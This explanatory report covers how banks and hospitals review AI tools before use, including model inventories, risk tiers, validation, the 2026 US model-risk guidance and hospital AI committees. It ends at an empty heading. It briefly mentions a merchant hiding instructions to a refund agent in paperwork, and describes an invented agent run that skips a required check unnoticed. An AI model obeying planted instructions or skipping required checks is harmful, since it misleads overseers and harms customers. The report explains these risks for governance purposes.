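# How banks and hospitals review AI tools before using them, and why AI agents are hard to test

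## What does a risk review ask, and what changes when the tool is an agent?

In a risk review, a bank or hospital decides whether to use an artificial intelligence (AI) tool, and on what conditions. Bank reviews grew out of model risk management, the practice of listing every quantitative model the bank relies on, ranking the models by the damage a wrong answer could do, and having independent staff check them. Hospital reviews focus on patient safety, privacy law and the clinician's right to make the final decision. Both kinds of review were developed for software that gives a person a score or recommendation and leaves that person to decide what to do.

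An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, choosing actions and using software tools with limited human direction. For example, a bank's agent may send a refund itself, and a hospital's may book an appointment. Reviewers can ask their usual questions about an agent, but several no longer have a fixed answer.

### The questions before approval

The forms differ between banks and hospitals, and so do the steps, but the substance comes down to seven questions:

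1. What is the tool for?
2. What harm does an error do, and can anyone undo it?
3. What evidence does the vendor have?
4. Does the tool work here, with these customers or patients?
5. Who watches it once it is running?
6. Who can stop it?
7. Who answers for it?

Reviewers first ask what the tool is for, because they can't judge whether an output is wrong without knowing its purpose. A readmission score may be good enough to decide which patients a nurse phones after discharge but far too rough to decide who gets a bed. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published examples of good and poor practice with AI. The poor examples included firms that developed tools without a clearly defined need, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

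To answer the harm question, reviewers consider how large the harm could be and whether it could be reversed. A bank that sets a credit limit too low can raise it the next day, but a hospital that misses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may be unable to undo the harm. Reviewers use the answer to assign the tool a risk tier, which determines how thorough the rest of the review is.

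Reviewers ask about vendor evidence and local evidence separately because a vendor measures its tool's performance on other institutions' customers or patients. Validation is an independent check that a tool is soundly designed and performs as claimed for its intended use. Local validation repeats that check on the institution's own data.

The last three questions are about what happens after a tool is approved. The FCA expects firms to have escalation triggers, fallback options and senior managers who are personally accountable, and The Paypers reports that some firms added governance only after they had deployed the tool. Hospitals have much the same concerns. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, a review of more than 200 studies, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) name safety, oversight and legal accountability as the worries that autonomy raises. They write that clinicians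 must be able to review what a system produces and keep final authority.

Banks record many of the answers in a model inventory. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) lists the usual fields: purpose and use, inputs and outputs, business line, risk tier, and the status of validation and monitoring. For a credit scorecard, the bank can fill in every field on the day it registers the model, and the entry stays accurate until the bank changes something.

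### From a score to an action

A predictive model turns input data into an estimate and takes no action. For example, a sepsis model uses vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a risk score, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do about it. A reviewer can run the model on last year's patient records and compare the scores with what happened to those patients.

A generative tool drafts text. The most common example in hospitals is ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Its output is harder to check, because two drafts of the same visit can be worded differently and both be acceptable, and a draft with an invented symptom can read as well as an accurate one. But a clinician usually reads and signs the draft.

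Each step an agent takes depends on the result of the one before. In a typical design, a program gives a language model the task and a list of tools, such as "look up a payment" or "issue a refund". The model picks a tool and supplies its inputs, and the program carries out the call and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The full sequence of steps, tool calls and results on one task is called the agent's trajectory.

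What counts as an agent is partly a matter of convention. Xu and colleagues count a healthcare system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: run in several steps where earlier results shape later ones, call outside tools as it runs, keep a memory of the task, or divide the work among several roles. They exclude static prediction, single-turn question answering and plain text generation. This definition is broad enough to include a program that searches patient records in a loop but can't change them. For a risk review, such a program is closer to a drafting tool than to something that moves money. The definition rightly applies to the whole system rather than the model inside it, a distinction buyers can easily miss. The same language model can power a note-writer and a booking agent, so a hospital that has approved the note-writer has learned little about the booking agent.

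### Two invented agents

The two agents below are invented examples. Each has a specification, which is a written statement of what the tool must do, may do and must never do.

The refund agent works for a bank.

1. It handles disputes that cardholders open about card payments, and it ends each one with a refund, a refusal or a handover to staff.
2. Before it ends a case it must check the payment record, the merchant's reply and any earlier disputes on the account, and it must write its reason in the case file.
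3. It may refund up to $500 per dispute, and only to the account that made the payment.
4. It must never refund the same payment twice, change a customer's details, or disclose account data to anyone except the account holder.
5. It must hand over every dispute above $500, every case with signs of a stolen identity, and every customer who asks for a person.

The referral agent works for a hospital.

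1. It reads referrals from outside doctors to the hospital's outpatient clinics and books a first appointment for each patient.
2. It must flag a referral as urgent whenever the referral meets the hospital's written criteria, and alert the triage nurse at once.
3. It may offer any open slot, move bookings that it made itself, and ask the referring doctor for missing information.
4. It must never close a referral without a booking or a handover, cancel another patient's appointment to make room, or give medical advice.
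5. It must hand over any referral that it cannot read, cannot match to one patient, or cannot place as urgent or routine.

The five lines cover a wide operating range, which is the whole set of conditions, inputs and system states in which the institution permits the tool to work. For the refund agent, this includes unrecognised payments, missing goods, double charges and subscriptions that the customer thought she had cancelled. Some customers write clearly, some write in a second language and some lie. Merchants send paperwork or never reply, and a dishonest one could hide instructions to the agent in the paperwork (prompt injection). The state of the bank's own systems also varies. The payment may still be pending, the account may be joint, the customer may have received a new card yesterday, or the payment system may send the money and then time out before it confirms. If the agent tries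 again after that timeout, it breaks line 4.

The referral agent receives typed letters, structured electronic forms and scanned faxes with handwritten notes in the margin. The sign that a referral is urgent may be in the opening sentence or in a laboratory result on page nine. Two patients may share a name and a birth year. A clinic may have no open slot for eleven weeks, or the records system may be down for maintenance and show yesterday's calendar.

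The harms differ too. One wrong refund costs the bank at most $500, and the bank may be able to reverse it. But the specification caps only the size of each refund, not the number, so a thousand wrong refunds overnight could cost $500,000. If the referral agent chooses a bad slot, the patient will notice and staff can fix it. A missed urgent flag is far worse, because the resulting routine appointment looks normal and the patient cannot recover the weeks lost waiting for it.

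### What the agent does to the questions

Suppose a customer disputes a $180 payment to an online shop. In Monday's run, the refund agent reads the shop's reply, finds a signed delivery receipt and refuses the claim. In Tuesday's run, given the same dispute, it starts with the account history, finds twelve years without a complaint and pays the refund. Narayanan and Nagaraj attribute such differences to sampling. The language model's output is partly random at every step of its reasoning, so the agent's choice of tools and the order it uses them in can vary between runs that start the same way. Tuesday's run also broke line 2 of the specification, because the agent never opened the shop's reply. Someone who monitors only the share of disputes that end in a refund would see nothing unusual.

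This weakens the answers to questions 3 and 4. A set of test runs covers only the paths the agent took during those runs. A different customer or a slower payment system could lead it to take other paths, and the number of tests needed to cover those grows quickly. The inventory entry also becomes less reliable, because the agent's inputs include whatever it decides to look up and its outputs include the actions it takes. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that even the agent's purpose can change if someone edits its instructions outside the bank's change procedure.

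Access to live records matters most for the harm question. An agent that can write to records carries very different risks from an equally accurate one that can only read them. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that standard model risk practice has no terms for this difference, and they propose scoring it. Their autonomy scale runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless a person steps in. At 3, a person reviews the logs daily. At 4, only exceptions reach a person, and at 5, nobody reviews individual actions. Both invented agents score 4. A separate impact scale gives 1 to a tool that only retrieves information, 5 to one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker, and 10 to one that writes directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation.

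The refund agent would fall somewhere between 5 and 10, because its $500 limit lowers the score. The referral agent is hard to place because the scale measures financial or operational harm, and a hospital would need to add injury to patients. The scheme is a proposal, illustrated with a simulated inventory of 17 agents. It offers a way to think about an agent's tier, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that the tiers predict losses.

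Monitoring the tool gets harder because the language model it runs on usually belongs to another company, which can replace it on its own schedule. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record a discussion between UK regulators and firms, members noted that vendors often make changes at short notice and that firms have limited control over them. Some members suggested circuit breakers, preset conditions that halt a system, for the riskier uses. But halting an agent is more complicated than switching off a score, because the agent may be partway through a task. If the refund agent stops after paying the customer but before writing up the case, the next employee to open the file may pay again. Question 6 therefore needs a second part about what state the tool leaves behind when someone stops it.

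Responsibility is the least settled of the seven questions. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, warns that as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them, the risks shift from harm inside one firm towards harm across the system. The Paypers reports that the FCA still plans to develop a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority. This suggests that firms now answer question 7 largely for themselves.

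Many risk managers seem to accept the diagnosis. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records several participants from regulated firms saying that traditional validation would not be sustainable as agents spread, and that tracing how inputs map to outputs no longer works well for complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The remarks are unattributed and come from firms that would gain from faster approvals, so they call for some caution. The same participants supported the existing UK framework, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

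### How much of current use is agentic

AI is now common in both sectors. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey. They found that 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, more than double the generative figure for 2024. The most common use was ambient documentation, at 73%. The survey had no category for agents, so it can't show how many hospitals use them. A hospital using something like the referral agent would have had to report it either as "other" or as scheduling, which the survey listed as a predictive use, with forecasts of missed appointments as an example. Xu and colleagues describe clinical adoption of agents as more limited than in many other fields, with most research still confined to benchmarks and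 controlled settings.

For banks, the nearest equivalent is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA that covers financial firms generally, including insurers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI and that 80% said they had already deployed agents. The 80% figure covers only the 105 firms that answered the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

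Other surveys give figures quite different from 80%. A June 2026 KPMG survey, reported in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity*, found that 51% of banks were piloting agents. A global survey in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* found that about 21% of financial firms were past the pilot stage. CIO Dive cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. Much of the variation probably comes from loose terminology. "Autonomy" could cover anything from level 2 to level 5 on the scale above, and many products are now called "agents" even though a person still approves each step.

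The UK survey is more useful here because it covered what the agents are allowed to do. Lewis Silkin reports that most of them recommend actions that people then decide on and carry out, and that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The refund agent would both approve customer outcomes and initiate payments, although its $500 limit looks modest.

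## How does a bank review an AI tool before using it?

Most US banks learned to review predictive models from one 21-page document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter issued with it. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser, but the basic procedure remains.

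In an invented example, a bank's analysts build a score that estimates the chance that a credit card applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within a year of getting the card. The score is based on the application form and the applicant's credit history. The card department plans to decline anyone whose estimate is above 8%.

### From inventory to approval

The card department first enters the score in the bank's model inventory. The entry should describe the score's purpose, inputs and outputs, name the people who built and validated it, and list any restrictions on its use. It should also give the dates of past and planned validations and how long the bank expects the score to remain valid. A department may not realise that its tool counts as a model, so many banks search for unreported models. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed institutions on model risk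 before the April change and found that 62% search the whole organisation for new models every year.

The model risk team then assigns the score a risk tier. *Model risk tiering* (Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian) describes two main methods. A scorecard adds up points for the model's features, while a decision tree uses a series of questions to reach a tier. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), a bank weighs a model's materiality and its inherent risk. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. Inherent risk covers the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. If the card score decides who gets credit in a $2 billion portfolio, it probably belongs in tier 1, the highest. If the bank deems a model immaterial, it may be enough to identify the model, monitor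 it, and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

These tiers mostly measure harm to the bank. The agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and ProSight found that institutions most often use tier 1 models to estimate future loan losses for accounting (88% of institutions) and to manage assets and liabilities (80%). The bank loses very little when it declines a creditworthy applicant because of the score, so the applicant's protection comes mainly from the consumer-protection and fair-lending checks.

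The score's developers test it first. If they built it on applications from 2021 to 2023, they would test it on applications they had held out from those years (an out-of-sample test), and then on applications from 2024 (an out-of-time test). They would also enter extreme values, such as an income of zero or a forty-year credit history, to find where the estimates stop making sense. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted developers to record the test plans and results in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the score to follow, because independent validators start from that record.

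The validators, who neither built the score nor will use it, review the developers' evidence, run their own tests and report what they find. Under the 2011 guidance, if they find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixes them. If nobody can fix them within the model's design, the bank should reject it.

Many approvals come with conditions. For example, the validators might find that the card score does poorly on people with less than a year of credit history, because the data used to build it contained few of them. The bank could approve the score but have a human underwriter decide those cases, and ask the card department to report on them after six months. In some circumstances, both versions of the guidance let a bank use a model before validation is complete, provided it limits the use or monitors the model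 more closely.

Banks continue to monitor and revalidate models after approving them. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate it again after any material change. ProSight found that more than 75% of institutions review tier 1 models annually and that about three in four validate them in full at least every two years. Eighty-two percent of respondents said that a review can lead to a new finding, but only 40% said that their institution would pause a model over a sufficiently severe problem until the problem was fixed.

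### Three lines of defence and effective challenge

Banks divide the work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. FICO, which sells credit scores, describes this arrangement in its *Survey* as industry best practice. The first line is the card department, which owns the score and is responsible for how well it performs. The second is the risk function, which sets the standards, manages validation and can restrict the score's use. The third is internal audit, which checks that the inventory is complete, that validations happened on time, and that the card department respected any limits, but doesn't validate the score again.

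The separation is meant to produce what the Federal Reserve and OCC call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. In 2011 they said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on card sales, lacks competence if they can't follow the statistics, and lacks influence if the card department can ignore their reports.

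The card department can't provide this challenge itself, even though it knows the customers best. It will complain if the score leads the bank to reject too many applicants, but it has less reason to complain if the bank approves too many, at least until the bank starts losing money on them. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage.

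A bank can easily make its model risk staff independent on an organisation chart. ProSight found that 89% of institutions have these staff report to an independent control group, such as the risk department. The 2011 guidance suggests a harder test of their influence, which is whether the bank can point to actual models it changed because of validation. If it can't, the staff probably have little influence, since it seems unlikely that every model they reviewed was excellent.

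### The three parts of validation

To assess **conceptual soundness**, the validator checks whether the model's design, including its method, data and assumptions, makes sense for the job. One test is sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and sees how far the estimate moves. If raising an applicant's income from $50,000 to $50,500 lowers her estimated risk of default from 3.0% to 2.9%, nothing looks wrong, but a jump to 9% would show that the model is unstable. The validator should also change several inputs together, since some faults appear only in combination. She should also check whether the people in the data used to build the model resemble those who will apply. A score built on data from branch customers may do badly on people who apply through a comparison website.

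**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's estimates with what happened. Its best-known form is backtesting, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. If the model gave each of 10,000 accepted applicants a 3% chance of default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If the applicants default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so the number should fall between roughly 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. A result of 390 would be well outside that range.

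The validator still has to find out why. The model may lack an important factor, or it may combine the right factors badly. The assumption that borrowers default independently may also have failed, because a rise in unemployment pushes many of them into default at once and makes the true range wider than the formula implies. A score can also rank applicants correctly by risk and still underestimate everyone's risk. The bank may be able to fix that by adjusting the score's scale, but a score that ranks people badly probably needs rebuilding.

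The bank has to wait a year for the full result because the score predicts default within 12 months. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore recommended early-warning measures to supplement a proper backtest, but not replace it. For a credit card, the bank could count customers who miss their first payment.

**Ongoing monitoring** checks that the score still works as customers, products and the economy change. It is useful for the bank to review overrides, the cases in which staff overrule the model. If underwriters approve applicants whom the score would have declined, and those customers repay much better than it predicted, the underwriters are probably noticing something that the model doesn't account for. According to the 2011 guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that keep improving the results, are a sign that the model needs revision. The bank can also compare the score with a credit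 bureau's score each month and investigate if they start to diverge.

Validators can do nearly all of this with stored data, because the finished score takes no action and always gives the same estimate for the same inputs. The bank's files contain those inputs and, for accepted applicants, whether they repaid. A validator can run several years of applications through the score in an afternoon, including a recession if the files go back far enough. One well-known gap is that the bank never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid, so it has to estimate their results or accept a small sample of them as an experiment. Stored data is much less useful for testing an agent, because an agent's actions affect what it encounters next.

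### When a vendor supplies the model

Banks often buy such scores instead of building them. ProSight found that 88% of institutions outsource at least part of the work on their models. When a bank buys a score, it also reviews the vendor in parallel, usually with a different team in charge. Vendor management led this review at 96% of institutions, and model risk staff were closely involved at 76%.

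The US agencies issued joint guidance on third parties in June 2023. Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023) reports that it applies to all of a bank's outside relationships and that one Federal Reserve governor opposed it. The guidance is based on the principle that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to others. Troutman Pepper's *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, and OCC Publish Proposed Interagency Guidance* (2021) made the same point about the draft.

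For the card score, the review would cover roughly the following:

- **Due diligence.** Before signing, the bank looks at the vendor's finances, security record, staff and other clients. It asks for test results and for a frank account of where the score performs badly.
- **Contract terms.** The contract should say who owns the applicants' data, how much notice the vendor must give before it changes the score, and how soon it must report a security breach.
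- **Audit rights.** The bank needs the right to inspect the vendor's controls or to receive an independent auditor's report on them.
- **Subcontractors.** The vendor may run its software on another company's cloud and buy data from a third. The bank needs to know who they are, and it should hear about replacements in advance.
- **Exit plan.** If the vendor fails or the bank ends the contract, the bank must get its data back and still be able to process applications the next morning.

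Scale makes these reviews difficult. Four US trade groups proposed reforms to third-party reviews in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). Independent Banker's article on the proposals, *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms*, describes banks that have hundreds or thousands of outside relationships but depend on a small number of providers. The trade groups have an interest in lighter rules, but the problem is real, because one bank has little bargaining power over a provider that the whole industry needs.

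Vendors often refuse to reveal how a score works, because the method is what they sell. The bank can still test the score without knowing the method. It can send in its own past applications, with the outcomes removed, and compare the vendor's estimates with what happened. It can change one input at a time to see how the score changes, which is called sensitivity analysis, and it can benchmark the score against another. It can also ask what population the vendor used to build the score, even if the vendor won't release the data. The 2011 guidance recommended that banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking in these cases, and that they monitor vendor models using the banks' own outcomes.

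A bank that has compared 50,000 of a predictive model's estimates with the actual outcomes knows a lot about the model's accuracy on the bank's own customers, even if it doesn't know how the model works. The bank can't as easily learn why the model gives a particular estimate, or what it will estimate for a kind of applicant missing from the bank's files.

Vendors do little to fill that gap. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said that vendors explain the hidden parts of their models very well or extremely well. Nearly half said that no more than a tenth of their vendors provide evidence of independent validation. When a vendor falls short, 54% of institutions record a validation finding and 44% monitor the model more often, but only 14% stop using the vendor. 96% said they had dropped no vendors for such failings in the past three years. Because a bank is unlikely to drop a vendor, its control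 is mostly over how it uses the model. It can narrow the score's use or add human checks.

### Security, privacy and fair treatment

Other specialists review the same score for risks that a validator might miss. The security team asks who can change the code, who can see the applicants' data and how the bank would notice an intruder. ProSight found that 78% of institutions make their technology or security teams responsible for cybersecurity risk. Privacy staff check that the score uses no more personal data than it needs and that a vendor can't reuse the data to train other products without permission. Consumer-protection staff read the screens and letters that applicants will see and check that someone can correct a mistake in an applicant's file.

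A credit score needs a fair-lending check as well. US rules require banks to tell applicants why they were declined, so even a highly accurate score could fail this check if nobody can explain its decisions. Risk.net's *From gatekeeper to coach* opens with a model risk manager who raised this problem after a large bank had moved its credit decisions to opaque machine-learning models.

The bank can test the reasons it gives. If the letter says the applicant's card balances were too high, a reviewer can copy the application, lower the balances and run the score again. If the estimate barely moves, the letter gave the wrong reason. Reviewers can also compare approval rates and errors between groups of applicants, and look for inputs, such as a postcode, that may stand in for race.

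Banks seem to run few bias or fairness tests on AI in general. Only 6% of institutions in ProSight's survey used them to review and control AI. Much of that AI drafts text and doesn't decide who gets a loan, so the figure doesn't show how many lenders skip these tests on credit scores.

### What changed in April 2026

The 2011 guidance came from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. All three agencies issued the replacement. The main differences are these:

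| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only "complex" methods; leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC later set one of $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
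| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, the bank's own validation and a contingency plan | The bank's own validation and monitoring; no explicit contingency plan |
| Non-compliance | No explicit statement | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance with the guidance |

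The new definition removes some tools from the guidance. A fixed rule such as "decline anyone with three missed payments" no longer counts as a model, but the card score does. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI. The $30 billion cut-off is not strict, because a smaller bank with many complex models may still find the guidance relevant.

The change in the last row of the table is smaller than it appears, though it has attracted the most attention. SR 11-7 was never formally binding. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that SR 11-7's references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it. Many treated it as binding, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes complaints that it was too prescriptive in practice,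 especially for small banks. The new text makes clear that the agencies can't criticise a bank merely for skipping an annual review. But a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, so the bank can still get into trouble if the unreviewed score causes heavy losses.

The agencies also dropped much practical detail. Orrick lists passages on analysing overrides, checking computer code and early-warning measures among the cuts. Banks can still do these checks, but a model risk manager can no longer cite a specific passage in the guidance when asking for a budget for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scores, including its appendix on compliance, but this did not change the lending laws.

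The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association thanked the agencies for practical and necessary updates. Risk.net's *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* describes a mixed reception among banks, most of which expect lighter supervision of model risk in the US and tighter supervision in Europe.

The UK took a different approach with SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The authority, part of the Bank of England, put it into effect in May 2024. The five principles cover how banks identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them independently, and reduce the remaining risk. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), the principles are also meant to support the safe adoption of new technology.

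SS1/23 applies to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the funds that a bank must hold against losses. A British lender without that permission is not covered, even if it relies heavily on credit scores. The US guidance has a similar gap below $30 billion, although which banks fall into it depends on their size and complexity. The UK authority presents its principles as expectations, while the US agencies state that theirs are not enforceable standards.

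### How banks review generative AI in practice

Risk.net, a trade publication, surveyed 44 banks in 2026 about how they manage model risk. According to its public overview, *Model Risk* (2026), some banks have as few as 25 to 74 models, while one of the largest US banks has 2,500 to 4,999. The full results are behind a paywall.

Review teams are taking on more AI work with flat resources. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain that they spend scarce staff time validating models of limited importance. SR 26-2 could relieve some of that pressure in the US if banks move the time to riskier tools instead of cutting the teams. The overview also reports that many banks have no documented plan for the failure of a tier 1 model. Validation before launch tends to be strong, but when a model later breaches its limits, some large lenders decide case by case whom to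 alert.

Almost a third of the banks have partly automated their testing of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. One method uses a second language model to grade the first one's output, so a bank can check thousands of answers that staff wouldn't have time to read. Few banks grant approval based on the grader's results without involving a person. That caution makes sense because the grader also needs validating and may miss the same mistakes as the model it grades.

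ProSight found that 71% of institutions used human review to control AI, far more than used any other method. But only one in five banks formally monitor whether such review works, according to Risk.net results reported in WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Among the respondents, four of the six global systemically important banks (those whose failure could damage the world's financial system) and two newer "challenger" banks track measures such as how many errors reviewers catch. If no other banks do, only about 30 answered the question, so the exact share matters less than the general pattern that most banks rely on human reviewers without measuring how often those reviewers miss something.

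The people who know how to validate models may also be losing oversight of generative AI. ProSight found that 59% of institutions now keep AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier, and 42% said they never validate the systems in it. Risk.net reports that most banks have set up AI governance committees but that ownership is fragmented. In a separate ProSight survey, *AI in Risk Management*, only 12% of chief risk officers called their framework for AI governance and approvals highly developed. A new inventory and committee could suit these tools better than the old procedure, but so far many banks seem to have moved the tools without arranging to validate them.

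Record-keeping is weaker still. A third of the banks keep no logs for their generative AI models, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. About half keep logs mainly for audits or for investigations after something goes wrong. Only one, a specialist European lender, said it records and reviews every prompt and output in live use. A missing log may be a minor nuisance for a tool that drafts emails, but without one for the refund agent, the bank could see the $180 leave the account and never be able to find out that the agent had not opened the shop's reply.

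## How does a hospital review an AI tool before using it?

A hospital usually gives the review to a committee of doctors, nurses, lawyers, compliance officers and IT staff, most of whom have other jobs. A large bank, by contrast, has a department of validators. Hospitals had no single document to learn the procedure from, as banks had with SR 11-7, so the steps vary from one hospital to the next.

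Suppose a hospital wants a sepsis alert. The software calculates a score for every patient every 15 minutes and pages a nurse when the score passes a threshold. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor.

### From the request to the committee

The alert needs a clinical sponsor, such as the head of emergency medicine, who explains why the hospital needs it and answers for its results afterwards. At UCI Health, an academic medical centre in California, nearly every discussion of a new tool starts with the problem it would solve, according to *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review. "Patients with sepsis wait too long for antibiotics on the night shift" would be a good reason for the alert, unlike "Other hospitals have one", because the hospital can measure the wait before and after introducing it.

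Some hospitals use a request form. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, describes the one at North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont. The applicant states what the tool does, which data it uses, who will supervise it, what it costs and which manager is responsible for it. Dale co-chairs the hospital's AI committee and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article, so the article is a better guide to how they want the procedure to work than to how well it works.

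The vendor then fills in a questionnaire. UCI Health asks about data privacy, bias and how transparent the algorithm is, and it has data scientists and AI researchers check the answers alongside IT staff. Valley Health System in New Jersey also asks how the vendor retrains the model and whether the model can "hallucinate", or make things up, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. For a sepsis alert, the reviewers should also ask how the vendor decided which patients in its own data had sepsis, because doctors and researchers use several definitions and a model can look much better under one than another.

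Privacy and security staff find out where patient data will go and who can read it. In early 2025, North Country hospital was considering an ambient documentation tool, and physicians asked whether patients had to agree first, since the vendor's servers would hold the recordings. The ethics committee recommended telling patients and getting their spoken or written consent. It also recommended a permanent group to handle AI, which led to the hospital's AI committee.

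Next, the reviewers assign the tool a risk tier. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk, and rigorously validates those that influence diagnosis or treatment. The sepsis alert would be high risk.

The request then goes to the committee. UCI Health's committee includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, lawyers, compliance officers and operational managers. The website of Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, describes a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on AI and automation. The network assesses each tool's clinical impact, risk to patients, use of private data and fit with the network's priorities. North Country's committee can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or deferral, and it writes a summary each time.

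Deepti Pandita, the doctor who leads UCI Health's committee, told Becker's that everyone who will use, implement, maintain or govern a tool has a seat on it. A bank's model risk manager might object, because banks keep a model's users out of its validation. Hospitals have a decent reason to include users. Nurses have to respond to a tool's bad alerts on every shift, so they have less incentive than a bank's card department to overlook its faults. But the committee still needs someone who can check the vendor's statistics and has no stake in the result.

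A tool can bypass the whole procedure if it arrives in an upgrade to the electronic health record, the software in which staff keep patients' notes and results. No one fills in a form because the hospital isn't buying anything. UCI Health runs its own "second pass" on algorithms built into its record system, and Batchelder and Dale argue that a hospital needs to know where these features are already running.

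### The faster route for administrative tools

Some hospitals give administrative tools a faster or lighter review, which leaves committees more time for clinical tools such as sepsis alerts. North Country has a fast track for administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis, clinical decision support or other direct decisions about care. Parkview gives scheduling assistants a lighter but still structured review. Hackensack Meridian describes no fast track or lighter review and requires a structured evaluation for every use of AI.

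A busy committee could easily misclassify the referral agent as a scheduling assistant because the agent books appointments. But under line 2 of its specification, it also makes the clinical decision of which referrals are urgent. North Country's rule would keep the agent off the fast track if the reviewers read the specification, but perhaps not if they went by the product's name.

A practice at WakeMed, a North Carolina hospital system, would catch it more reliably. Its chief medical information officer told Becker's that WakeMed had always kept a person between the AI and the patient.

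### What local validation measures

Reviewers need to test a high-risk tool on the hospital's own past patients, using only data recorded before any sepsis began. They need to measure four things.

Discrimination is how well the score separates patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores give 1.0.

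Calibration is whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome actually occurs. If a tool is well calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 10% should develop sepsis. Banks check calibration with a backtest.

Even a good model may need a different threshold at each hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The model, made by Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, scores patients from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need a threshold of 14 and another would need 37. If the first used 37, it would miss more patients than it expected.

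Alert burden is the work the tool creates for staff. At these four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The researchers also simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. This cut alerts substantially, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Subgroup performance is whether the tool works worse for some groups of patients than for others. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the differences mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. UC Davis Health checked a model that identifies patients who may need extra help to stay out of hospital. According to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, the UC Davis team compared the emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays the model predicted with those that occurred, by race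 and ethnicity, gender and location. If the model underestimated the risk for one group, that group would get less help than it needed.

### Why a good AUROC can still mean mostly false alarms

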